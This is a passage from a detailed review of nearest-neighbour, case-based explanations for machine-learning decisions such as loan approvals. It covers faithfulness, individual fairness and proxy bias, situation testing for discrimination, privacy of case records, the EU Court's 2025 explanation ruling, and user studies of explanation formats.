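| KernelICL | Average of 55 tables | 82.9% | 82.8% to 82.9% |

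Forest cover was the only one of Card and colleagues' nine datasets with a clear loss. The NN-kNN figures somewhat overstate performance in both columns, because the researchers used accuracy on the test data to decide when to stop training.

These explanations are sound, but they may be far too long to read. Card and colleagues found that most predictions depend on a substantial share of the training cases, because the cases left out of a shorter list could still change the result. The ten nearest cases alone gave the same prediction as the full model for 99% of the Lending Club loans, but only 77% of the forest data.

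Miftachov and colleagues measure the problem with perplexity, which expresses how many equally weighted cases would be as spread out as the actual weights:

perplexity = exp( −Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ )

The formula requires weights that add up to 1. Weights of 78%, 22% and almost nothing give a perplexity of 1.7. In KernelICL's most accurate settings, the average perplexity was 12% to 29% of the number of training cases, depending on the version. With 10,000 loans, that would be like averaging 1,200 to 2,900 of them. Limiting the model to five neighbours reduced its average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.3%, a loss many lenders might accept for an explanation short enough to fit on a screen.

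A sound explanation can seem to contradict the prediction if the screen shows only some of the cases behind it. NN-kNN sometimes predicts correctly even though the most influential cases belong to another class, because many less influential cases together outweigh them. In one example, it rated a sentence from a film review as neutral, though the two most influential sentences were one negative and one positive. The 2025 version also compares each query with only a sample of the stored cases, such as 500, so it may miss the best match. Its developers have not yet formally tested whether people find the explanations clear.

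The larger gap is that the formula doesn't explain why two cases are close together, and Card and colleagues acknowledge that this is still difficult to explain. The network learned the positions from all the training data, so a loan with no weight in Q's prediction may still have helped move B closer to Q. Dodge's objection no longer applies to the last step of the calculation, but the earlier steps are as opaque as in any other network.

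Comparing the neighbours with the query feature by feature can give some insight. Miftachov and colleagues did this for 154 patients in a diabetes dataset, using five neighbours. KernelICL predicted 116 patients correctly, and an ordinary k-NN search predicted 106. KernelICL's neighbours were especially close to the patient in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors in the medical literature, and less close in skin thickness. Their average gap in glucose was 0.59 times the average for all features, compared with 1.21 times in the ordinary search. Without understanding the network, a doctor could check whether that emphasis makes sense, although the researchers say it needs clinical validation.

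## Checking fairness and privacy

Cases can match a model's reasoning closely and still make an unfair decision look reasonable, because the model may be unfair, or the past decisions may have been. Similarity also has a more direct connection with fairness. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) define fair treatment as giving similar people similar chances:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

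Here x and y are two people, M gives each person's chances of each outcome, D measures how far apart those chances are, and d is the distance between the people. With only two outcomes, D can be the difference between the two probabilities. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same school whose grades and test scores are similar, so the distance between them is only 0.01. One comes from a richer family and has a 0.9 chance of admission, while the other has a 0.7 chance. The difference of 0.2 is much larger than 0.01, so the system is unfair by this definition.

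Researchers call this individual fairness, as opposed to group fairness, which compares rates between groups. The definition depends entirely on the similarity measure d, which Dwork and colleagues don't supply. They say d should be specific to the task, public and open to debate, and that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They admit that justifying it is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues remark in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that the definition in a way "outsources" the problem to whoever chooses d.

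### Why equal weights are not a justification

Equal weighting gives a distance between people, but no reason to think that those who are close by that measure deserve the same treatment. If a regulator asked why one missed payment should count as much as ten years of age, the lender could only answer that the two differences are equal when measured in standard deviations.

The definition also needs an absolute scale, which equal weighting doesn't provide. B, the defaulted loan, is 1.06 from applicant Q. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the definition would allow the model to approve one for certain and reject the other for certain. If the lender divided every distance by 10, their chances of approval could differ by at most 10.6 percentage points. Dividing by 10 keeps the neighbours in the same order, so nobody looking at the similar cases would notice, but it could change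 whether the model meets the definition.

Ben-David and colleagues point out that when decisions are yes/no and the features vary continuously, with no gaps between types of applicant, only a model that gives everyone the same decision can satisfy the condition. Any lender with a cut-off refuses someone who is almost identical to someone it accepts. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by letting the system decide partly at random, with the probability of approval changing gradually with the features, but a borderline applicant may not like having a loan decided by chance.

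### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly isn't enough to make a system fair. A system that recommends rejecting every college applicant treats them all alike, but applicants who would have done well can reasonably complain. The same is true of a system that raises everyone's risk score for no reason.

He also argues that nobody can measure similarity without first making moral judgements. Suppose two universities use admissions systems that take race into account. The first system has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The second adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation, so a black applicant with 1250 points counts as similar to a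 white applicant with 1400. For either system, a designer could write a distance function under which it satisfies the formula, so people can tell the two apart only by judging which use of race is fair.

He also objects that some moral values can't be traded against each other at any fixed rate. A distance formula sets such a rate for every pair of features, even when all the weights are equal.

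Fleisher recommends keeping the method but using it alongside comparisons between groups, which can reveal biases that only show up in the totals. His argument also suggests that people designing a search for similar cases should agree on which differences between applicants may fairly count before they choose features and weights.

### Searching with or without protected attributes

Discrimination law protects attributes such as sex and ethnicity. Suppose half the stored applicants are women, and sex is included in the distance as a standardised column. A mismatch in sex then adds 4 to the squared distance, while the total squared distance between Q and B is 1.13. A woman would therefore see almost only other women's loans. If the lender has treated women worse than men, the decisions she sees would look consistent, and she would have almost no men's loans to compare with her own.

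Leaving sex out of the distance calculation lets both men and women appear among the similar cases. Sex should still be kept in a separate, restricted file where the law allows this, because the checks described below require knowing who belongs to which group.

There is also an argument for using protected attributes in the search, because the same value can mean different things in different groups. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, give the example of one community where high grades in economics predict success at university and another where excellence in sport does. Their method can learn separate feature weights for each group. Dwork and colleagues think that a computer can learn distances within a group more easily than distances between groups, which may require human insight. A lender that used protected attributes this way would have to explain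 why an applicant's sex or ethnicity changes who counts as similar, and the law might not allow their use.

Age is also a protected attribute in many countries, and removing it from the loan example would change the nearest case from a defaulted loan to a repaid one.

### Proxies

Dropping a protected attribute doesn't remove all information about it. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes this approach as too permissive because other features, such as zip codes, can be highly correlated with ethnicity. Such features are called proxies. Dwork and colleagues warn that the users and companies involved may both be unaware of them.

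Proxies can separate groups in a search even when each one is fairly weak. Suppose two groups are the same size and their averages on a standardised column differ by one standard deviation. The squared difference on that column averages 1.5 for two people from the same group and 2.5 for two people from different groups. With five such columns, being from the other group adds an average of 5 to a person's squared distance, which is more than the 4 added by a difference of two missed payments.

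Equal weights can either limit the influence of past bias or increase it. Suppose a lender uses ten features, one of which is the average income in the applicant's district. With equal weights, that feature accounts for 10% of the average squared distance. If staff used to reject people because of where they lived, weights estimated from those decisions could make the district count for much more, so equal weights are safer. But if the database has five columns about the district, such as house prices and unemployment, alongside the nine other features, equal weights give the district 36%. Making the five columns share the weight of one brings it back to 10%.

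Equal weights affect only which cases the search returns. If the outcome recorded beside a case is biased, it remains so under any weights.

One test for proxies is to look at who the neighbours are. If 30% of the stored applicants are women and the features carry no information about sex, about 30% of each woman's neighbours should be women. If the figure is 70%, the features carry a lot of information about sex. Repeating the test with one column removed at a time shows which columns are responsible. Some may be worth keeping, since a feature such as income can differ between men and women and still affect whether someone can repay. Each of these columns therefore needs a justification, but deleting them all automatically would be a mistake.

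### Small groups

People from small groups tend to get worse matches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 stored applicants belong to a minority, and both groups are spread over three features in the same way. The nearest minority case is then typically about 4.6 times as far from a query as the nearest majority case. A search that ignores group membership will return majority cases 99% of the time. These are good evidence if the features mean the same in both groups, but can mislead if they don't, as with the economics grades. Searching only among the minority gives cases from the right group that differ much more in income, age and payment record. (A standardised column marking the minority has much the same effect, because a mismatch on a rare category outweighs nearly everything else.)

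A cut-off for poor matches can hide this problem. If the designer sets the cut-off so that 95% of stored cases have a neighbour close enough to show, the other 5% could include every member of a group that makes up 4% of the records. The lender should count how often applicants from each group are told that no past applicant is similar enough.

### Biased decisions as precedents

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) says that explanations by example treat past decisions as precedents, to be followed unless the new case is significantly different. This is reasonable only if the past decisions were sound. The paper describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a model that was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters. The authorities then told the families to pay the money back.

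If a caseworker had checked one of those flags against the most similar past cases, and many of the parents in them also had dual nationality and a flag on their file, the new flag would have looked consistent with past practice. It would then have become part of the case base and made the next flag look even more consistent.

Clear labels reduce this risk. "Defaulted" is evidence about repayment because it records what the borrower did, whereas "refused" records only what the staff decided. A screen that explains a predicted risk should never count a past refusal as a bad outcome. Real outcomes can be biased too, as at Fleisher's first university, where racism reduced the recorded success.

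Past decisions can also help someone to challenge a decision. Ben-David and colleagues argue that it should be possible to prove individual unfairness with a small set of people, such as a rejected student and a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades. A stored case of an applicant who got a loan with a weaker record is the same sort of evidence, but the lender has to show the decision as well as the repayment outcome. It therefore seems too strong for Prajescu and Confalonieri to conclude that explanations by example can't be challenged, and so don't satisfy European rules that require this.

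They add that a test of individual fairness should identify who was mistreated. Distance alone can't do this, because it is the same in both directions between Q and B. If the two get different decisions, the test also needs to specify which decision is better for the applicant.

### The consistency score

Zemel and colleagues propose a score for how similarly a model treats neighbours. For N people, it is:

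C = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σ_{j in kNN(i)} ŷⱼ |

Here ŷᵢ is the model's decision about person i, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and kNN(i) is the set of that person's k nearest neighbours. If the model approves an applicant and three of the four nearest neighbours, the difference is |1 − 0.75| = 0.25. If it refuses a second applicant and all four neighbours, the difference is 0. The average is 0.125, so the score for these two applicants is 0.875. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the neighbours' total instead of their average. With four neighbours, a model that approved everyone would then score 0.25 instead of 1, which can't be what Zemel and colleagues intended.)

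A model that refuses everyone gets a perfect score of 1, which illustrates Fleisher's first objection. A model that openly discriminates can also score 1. If the distance includes sex, or enough proxies for it, each applicant's neighbours may all be of the same sex as the applicant, and a model that approves all men and refuses all women would then get a perfect score.

Zemel and colleagues also measure the difference between the two groups' average decisions, which here would be 1, the worst possible value. Anyone who reports the consistency score should also report this difference and leave protected attributes out of the distance calculation.

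### Situation testing

In a situation test, as used in discrimination cases, investigators compare how an organisation treats similar people who differ in a protected attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, do this with past decisions. For each member of a protected group, the program finds the k most similar people inside the group and the k most similar people outside it. It then compares the two refusal rates:

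Δ = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the share refused inside the group and p₂ the share refused outside it. If the difference is significant, the program labels the person as discriminated against. Luong and his co-authors then train a classifier on these labels to describe where discrimination occurs. To keep a new model from learning it, they change the decisions for the labelled people before training.

A lender needs the full file of applications to run this test, because a case base of accepted loans includes nobody who was refused.

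Suppose a lender refused an applicant from an ethnic minority, and k is four. The lender first runs the test with equal weights, then again with more weight on the applicant's district:

| | Refused, of the 4 nearest minority applicants | Refused, of the 4 nearest other applicants | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| More weight on district | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The decisions are the same in both rows, and only the neighbours have changed. If the district is a good reason to refuse a loan, the second row is the better comparison. If the district matters mainly because the minority lives there, the second row hides the discrimination. The test can't show which is true, so the lender should choose and justify the distance before running it. If the lender changes the distance later, it should report both results.

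*From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns a weighted distance from data for this kind of test. Learning the weights makes it harder for the lender to pick a convenient result. But any method that learns from the decisions under investigation needs a safeguard. The features that staff used to exclude a group may predict those decisions best, and giving them a high weight could cause the test to miss the discrimination.

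Four neighbours on each side are also too few. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, subtract a margin of error from Δ:

w = 1.645 √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k )

For the first row, w is 0.504, so the lower limit is just below zero and the difference isn't quite significant at the 5% level. With 40 neighbours on each side and the same refusal rates, the lower limit would be 0.34. They say that 30 is a common number in situation tests carried out without algorithms. The formula is unreliable for small groups. If all four minority neighbours were refused and none of the other four were, the margin would be zero, which would imply certainty from only eight people. Exact methods for small samples avoid this problem.

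The choice of group matters too. Suppose a lender refuses women from a minority but treats minority men and other women well. Testing sex and minority status separately may reveal little, because the lender treats most women and many members of the minority normally. Alvarez and Ruggieri found that testing each attribute separately didn't account for discrimination against people with a combination of attributes. Treating minority women as a separate group addresses this but leaves fewer people to compare, so the neighbours are farther away.

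### Using a causal model to choose the comparison

Zhang, Wu and Wu proposed in 2016 to choose the features for situation testing with a causal model, a diagram of which features affect which others. The distance includes only features that directly affect the decision and weights each difference by its effect on the decision. This excludes irrelevant features, which equal weighting can't do, but it doesn't show whether a feature's effect is fair. For example, if staff used district as a reason for refusal, the distance would still include it.

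Alvarez and Ruggieri keep the equal weights, using Gower's distance, but change which people the program compares. They argue that comparing a woman with men who earn the same salary ignores how being a woman may have lowered hers. Their program uses a causal model to estimate what her record would look like if she were a man, then searches for men whose records resemble that estimate. For a woman who earns $35,000, the estimated salary as a man is $50,796.

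They tried this on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, including 1,712 women. In the simulation, being a woman lowers salary by an average of $15,000 and account balance by about $5,700. The bank's model doesn't use gender. It approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance is more than $225,000. With 15 neighbours on each side, standard situation testing flagged 55 women, and the new method flagged 288, including all 55.

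The 55 cases show that, in the standard test, small mismatches near a cut-off can look like discrimination. This model always makes the same decision for a man and a woman with the same salary and balance, so perfect matches would have produced no cases. In the flagged cases, the women's neighbours had an average score of about $224,800, just below the cut-off, and the men's averaged about $227,900, just above it. Before acting on a result, a lender should check whether the two sets of neighbours are alike.

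The 288 cases depend on the causal model. Alvarez and Ruggieri knew the right model because they wrote the simulation. For real data, they say, the model expresses an agreed view that may not be the only one or the correct one. Hidden causes that affect several features at once are also hard to test for. EU law on indirect discrimination covers rules that put women at a disadvantage without mentioning gender. That is the reply if a bank objects that a woman repays a loan from her actual salary, not the one she would have had as a man. The test provides only initial evidence, which someone still has to argue in court.

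### Learning similarity from people's judgements

A designer can also ask people to judge similarity instead of deriving it from the data. In Christina Ilvento's method, the designer asks human arbiters how similar various people are for the task in question, and builds a distance from the answers. Fleisher finds this promising, since people can often recognise unfairness without being able to state a rule for it, but he worries that the arbiters may share a bias. If loan officers generally overestimate the risk of lending to a minority, asking 100 of them instead of 10 gives a steadier answer that is just as biased.

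*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) applies this approach to data on criminal defendants. It compares distances learned from human judgements with Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance, which need no such judgements. Some of its tests use each distance to find a person's neighbours, then check how well the neighbours' ratings predict that person's rating. A distance that does well on these tests reproduces the raters' opinions, including any unfair ones.

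Other methods learn feature weights while trying to remove information about group membership. Zemel and colleagues look for a new description of each person that preserves most of the original information, predicts the outcome and makes it hard to tell which group the person belongs to. The designer sets how much each of these three aims counts, which is again a judgement about what matters. In *iFair*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) also learn a weight for each attribute as part of a fairer description of the data. A loan officer could be shown the learned weights but would find little meaning in the new descriptions.

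### Comparing explanation quality between groups

Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues studied this in 2022 with data from finance, health care, college admissions and criminal justice. They used methods that approximate a complex model with a simpler one, such as LIME, and found significant differences between groups in how well the approximation matched the model. They didn't test similar cases, but the same check is easy to run on the agreement score:

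G = max over groups g of (A − A_g)

where A is the agreement score for everyone and A_g is the score for group g. Suppose the neighbours agree with the model for 94% of the majority and 74% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the test cases. The overall score is 92%, which looks good, and G is 18 percentage points. With only 50 minority test cases, the standard error of the 74% would be about 6 points, so the gap would probably be real, but its size would be uncertain.

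A lender can compare each group's average distance to the nearest case and its share of self-refuting explanations in the same way. If the minority does worse on all these measures, changing the weights may not help much, because the case base may contain too few similar people. Ben-David and colleagues (2025) show how to add up individual cases of unfairness by group while keeping the evidence for each one, which would let a lender look at the people behind a gap.

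### The people in the case base

One of Dodge's objections to explaining predictions with similar cases is that a case is a record of a real person, who may never have expected a stranger to read it. He warns that an anonymised record may still contain enough details, such as gender, race, birth date and location, for someone to identify the person indirectly. It also matters who sees the record. He asks whether the recipient of a botched robot delivery should be able to see earlier deliveries, and whether the answer would be different for a developer.

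People can still be identified after their names are removed. Suppose each loan record shows the applicant's age in years (50 possible values), income to the nearest thousand (80), missed payments (5) and district (100). With two million possible combinations and only 10,000 records, most applicants would probably have a combination that no one else shares. Dropping the district and grouping ages into five bands and incomes into eight leaves 200 combinations, with an average of 50 people in each. Some combinations will still contain only one person, so the program should also check that every record it shows matches a minimum number of others.

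This doesn't fully protect privacy either. If all 50 people in a band defaulted, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in that band learns that the neighbour defaulted.

The search can also reveal private information. Someone who knows that a colleague is 45 and earns 48,000 could enter those values and read the closest record, which in the loan example is C's. If the screen shows exact distances and gives each record the same label every time, someone who knows the scaling can work out C's income, age and missed payments from the distances to four different queries, even if those values are shown only in bands. The lender can reduce these risks by allowing searches only for real applications, logging each search and showing similarity in broad categories.

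Protecting privacy can make the explanations less fair. People in small groups are the easiest to identify, so a rule that sets a minimum group size will hide their records most often, and new applicants from the same group will then see fewer relevant cases. The lender may still be able to show a default rate for a larger set of people. But if it shows the rate for the nearest 50 people and then for the nearest 51, the difference reveals whether the 51st person defaulted.

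### What the EU Court of Justice decided in 2025

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people certain rights to an explanation of automated decisions. Prajescu and Confalonieri note that it entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

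The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so giving her only a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

Similar cases alone probably don't meet this standard. An equally weighted search uses nothing from the model, so its results can't show which principles the model applied to someone's data. Cases found with the model's weights come closer, but the applicant would still have to guess the principles from the examples. Having a loan officer make the final decision doesn't necessarily remove the duty to explain. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated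 decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

The 2025 ruling also covers information that a company wants to withhold because it contains trade secrets or other people's personal data. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a blanket rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

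This shows who decides such disputes but doesn't give a lender general permission to show applicants other customers' records. For most applicants, it would be safer to explain how the predicted risk would change with a higher income or one more missed payment. The lender could add the default rate for a large group of similar people and let only authorised staff see the individual cases.

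## What studies of users have found

Researchers have asked people to rate explanations that use similar past cases, tested whether people can predict what the model will do, and counted how often people decide correctly. The results on these measures can conflict even within one study. Loan officers, for example, may like seeing similar cases beside a prediction but decide no more accurately with them. High ratings alone are therefore little reason to expect better decisions.

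### Whether people like the cases

Early evidence favoured explaining predictions by past cases. In 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey showed people predictions about whether drinkers were over the legal driving limit. Each prediction came with a past case, a rule or no explanation, and people judged how convincing it was. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson report in *Cases are King* that cases did decisively better than rules.

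Their own study, also on blood alcohol, compared ways to present a past case. The 89 participants, most with a background in science or technology, each saw 12 predictions. The past cases were found by a search that weighted five features equally. The screen showed the nearest case alone, the nearest case with a table or text describing the similarities and differences, or the nearest case over the limit beside the nearest one under it. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5.

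Gates and colleagues expected the pair of cases to help people judge how far the nearest case applied, but it got the lowest ratings. These are the significant differences:

| Rating compared with the pair of cases | Good information | Convincing | Trust in future decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case alone | not significant | +0.30 | +0.26 |
| Nearest case with a table | +0.40 | +0.37 | +0.32 |
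| Nearest case with a text | +0.37 | not significant | +0.25 |

The three formats in the table did not differ significantly from each other. After adjusting for how similar the cases were and whether the prediction was correct, all three did better than the pair on every question.

The study doesn't show that designers should leave out the nearest unlike neighbour. About half of the 12 predictions were wrong and nobody told the participants which, so lower trust was a sensible response. The study also didn't test whether the pair helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. According to Gates and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh found that a nearest unlike neighbour made little difference overall, but was useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect.

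Similar cases also got good ratings in a study of house values. *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 86 people recruited online. Each person saw forty houses, with a model's prediction of whether the value was high or low. The prediction came with a bar chart of how much each feature mattered, tables of similar houses with high and low values, both, or no explanation. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5, then took a short test in which they predicted the model's output for another house.

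| What people saw | "I understand the prediction" | Enough information | More confident | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.52 | 8.40 |
| Bar chart of features | 3.92 | 3.76 | 3.68 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 4.07 | 4.02 | 3.98 | 8.83 |
| Both | 4.13 | 4.10 | 3.98 | 8.56 |

Participants rated explanations that showed similar houses significantly higher than the bar chart or no explanation. Adding the bar chart to the similar houses made no significant difference, and some participants felt overwhelmed by the amount of information.

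### Whether people understand the model better

People felt they understood more with the bar chart than with no explanation, but they were significantly worse at predicting the model's answers. Several found it hard to work out how much a feature had to change to alter the prediction. Those who saw similar houses had the highest average test score, but it wasn't significantly higher than the score with no explanation.

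The test may have been too easy to show a benefit, as Adhikari and colleagues suspect. The new house was similar to the one participants had just seen, so anyone who repeated the model's last answer would often have been right.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, set a harder test. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and that a program was advising them on their insulin dose. One group saw rules with the advice, such as the temperature at which the dose should change. Another group saw two past situations. For example, the program might recommend a lower dose at 8 °C, and add that the same advice had been right the day before, at 7 °C, but that a normal dose had been right two months earlier, at 31 °C. A third group saw only the advice.

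After 18 practice rounds, participants saw 30 new situations without advice. They predicted what the program would recommend and picked the factor that would decide it. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved the predictions. Rules helped people pick the deciding factor, but examples did no better than the advice alone. This isn't surprising, because someone who sees one day at 7 °C and another at 31 °C has to work out that temperature was the deciding factor, and even then knows only that the threshold lies in between.

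People were also poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between how well they thought they understood the program and how well they predicted its advice was −0.007. A lender that asks its loan officers whether similar cases help them understand the model will therefore learn little about whether the cases actually help.

### Whether people make better decisions

In a second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave another 45 people advice that was wrong a third of the time. For instance, the program recommended a higher dose for heat only above 31 °C, when the correct threshold was 26 °C. Participants learned during practice that the advice could be wrong, then chose the dose in 30 situations.

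People who saw either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people who saw none (p = 0.049 for rules and p < 0.001 for examples). The share of correct decisions didn't differ significantly between the groups, though it was highest with examples. Dodge, who argues against explaining predictions with similar cases, says the explanations had essentially no effect other than misleading users. That is a little harsh, because the experiment counted following good and bad advice together, and since accuracy didn't fall, the examples must have led people to accept good advice as well as bad. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference in accuracy, of about one standard deviation.

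Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Half of their 26 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was LIME's estimate of how much each feature or word mattered. For the other eight, it was the two nearest training cases by plain Euclidean distance, with each one's true outcome and the model's prediction for it.

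With similar cases, people were right 71% of the time on both tasks, compared with about 60% alone. The improvement was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for incomes (p = 0.07). With LIME, they scored 61% and 64%, no significant improvement. The model itself was right on 62.5% of the cases in the study. Combining the two tasks shows where the difference came from:

| | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
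|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70% | 44% |
| With the prediction and LIME | 88% | 21% |
| With the prediction and two similar cases | 88% | 44% |

Each explanation, whether from LIME or similar past cases, came with the model's prediction. When the prediction was right, people benefited from it equally with either explanation. When it was wrong, LIME halved their accuracy, while similar cases left it unchanged.

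People relied heavily on how the model had done on the two neighbours. They made 78 decisions with similar cases when the model was wrong:

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

Two wrong predictions among the neighbours were an easy warning to notice. In this study the warning was also perfectly reliable, because it never appeared when the model's prediction for the new case was correct, but that is unlikely to hold for a larger set of cases. A single wrong prediction should also have made people cautious, but it didn't. The benefit depended on showing both the true outcome and the model's prediction for each neighbour. A loan officer who sees only that a past applicant defaulted can't tell whether the model predicted it.

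The gain over the model alone may disappear in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included many wrong predictions in their study. On a normal sample, their models were right 80.8% of the time for incomes and 75.4% for professions. If people responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the study, their accuracy with similar cases would be about 81% and 76%, almost the same as the models'. With LIME, it would be about 73% on both tasks. Similar cases would still be the better explanation, but a lender might do just as well by accepting every prediction.

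Eleven participants preferred LIME, ten preferred similar cases and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred LIME made better decisions with similar cases. Some liked LIME's highlighting because it helped them scan a biography faster, but scanning faster may also have made them miss things.

### When similar cases make errors look right

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments with images, involving 349 people, in which a system explained a neural network's answers by retrieving similar cases. People who saw these cases rated the network's mistakes as more correct than people who didn't. Their trust fell once the error rate rose above 4%.

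Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, reported three user studies with error rates from 3% to 60%. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and reasonable, and rated their trust in the system and satisfaction with it. The examples affected only how participants perceived errors.

Neighbours with the same odd shape as the query probably make a mistake look reasonable, as with the Kannada digits in Ford and Keane's 2025 study. This helps a developer who wants to know why the network failed, but it is harmful if it persuades someone to accept the wrong answer.

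### Whether people think the decision is fair

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked people in Britain about hypothetical decisions that went against someone. In one, a computer refused Sarah the cheapest car insurance. The case-based explanation described Claire, a similar driver who had an accident the following year. Other explanations gave the weight of each factor, what Sarah would have to change to get a different result, or how often people in her demographic groups got each result.

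When 325 people each saw one of four styles of explanation or none, the style made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. Another 65 people compared all four styles for the same decision. They were less likely to think that the process was fair and that it used appropriate factors when they saw the case-based explanation, especially compared with the explanation of what would have changed the result.

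Interviews with 19 people suggest why. One objected that a person might do well even if someone similar had done badly, because other factors could have been involved. Another said that a lender should look at an applicant's ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". Participants also wanted explanations that told people what they could do differently, which Sarah can't learn from Claire's accident.

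These objections are partly to the use of a single case, but using more cases doesn't necessarily satisfy people. In the 2019 study by Dodge and colleagues, 160 people recruited online each rated the fairness of six predictions about reoffending. The explanation usually gave the share of identical defendants who had the predicted outcome. One participant thought it unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. Others doubted that any two people are identical once you consider more about them.

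On average, participants rated case-based explanations as less fair than two of the other three styles, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.06 and p = 0.08). The difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for participants' existing views on machine learning and on using race as a feature.

The choice of predictions may also have put similar cases at a disadvantage. For a third of the predictions each participant saw, changing the defendant's race would have changed the model's prediction. Such predictions made up only about 2% of the test data, and the model was barely more than 50% confident in them. A list of identical defendants will then often be split nearly in half between the two outcomes, and people are right to find that unconvincing. A low rating for an explanation can therefore mean that it exposed a bad prediction. Explanations about the individual defendant, including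 similar cases, were better than general descriptions of the model at revealing which predictions were unfair because of race, though the evidence for similar cases was again only marginal (p = 0.07).

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may be due to whether the examples could show that the model was wrong. In the insulin experiment, one of the two examples always showed the recommended dose being right. Chen and colleagues describe a similar restriction in an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which found no advantage for examples. That study used only examples that the model had predicted correctly, one from the predicted class and one from another. Participants therefore never saw the model fail on a similar case, which was the most useful warning in Chen and colleagues' study.

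| Study | Cases shown | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | One past situation in which the same advice was right, one in which different advice was | Followed the advice more often |
| *Play MNIST For Me!* | Similar cases from a system paired with the network | Judged mistakes to be more correct |
| Chen and colleagues | The two nearest cases, including any the model got wrong | Rejected more wrong predictions than with LIME |

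This explanation fits the results, but the experiments were not designed to test it, and they differ in other ways. People can check a digit in an image by eye, but they can't check a loan applicant's future repayment from a table, so past outcomes add more information in lending. Text may differ from both. In the biography task, some participants learned from the neighbours which words and organisations were typical of a profession, and changed their minds. This happened less often in the income task.

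Expertise probably matters too, but Ford and Keane (2022) note that very few studies consider how it affects people's understanding of explanations. Most of the participants described here were not experts in the task. In Chen and colleagues' study, the five who did worst without help improved from 43.8% to 52.5% when they saw similar cases, which suggests that the cases can partly make up for a lack of knowledge. But five people are far too few to be sure, and those who do worst on one test tend to improve on the next anyway. The fraud analysts at a Dutch bank who rated a case-based tool as useful were experts, but nobody measured whether it improved their decisions.

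People also use the cases for different purposes. Someone guessing an income treats two similar people as evidence, but someone judging whether a refusal was fair may object to the comparison itself, even if it is accurate. Applicants may therefore not accept an explanation that worked well for loan officers.

### Equal and unequal weights have not been compared on people

None of these studies varied the feature weights while keeping everything else the same. Gates and colleagues weighted features equally. Chen and colleagues used an unweighted distance, but age and working hours would have counted far more than occupation unless they also scaled the features. The network studies took their weights from the model. The explanations in the reoffending study often used exact matches, for which the weights make no difference.

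The house-value study combined both approaches. Adhikari and colleagues fitted a linear model around each house z, with coefficients w, and measured its distance from another house t as

b(t) = D(wᵀt, wᵀz) × D(t, z)

where D can be ordinary Euclidean distance. The first factor measures how far apart the two houses' scores are in the linear model, and the second is an equally weighted distance between their features. (If the scores are identical, the result is zero, however different the houses are.) People liked the cases this formula found, but they might have liked equally weighted ones just as much.

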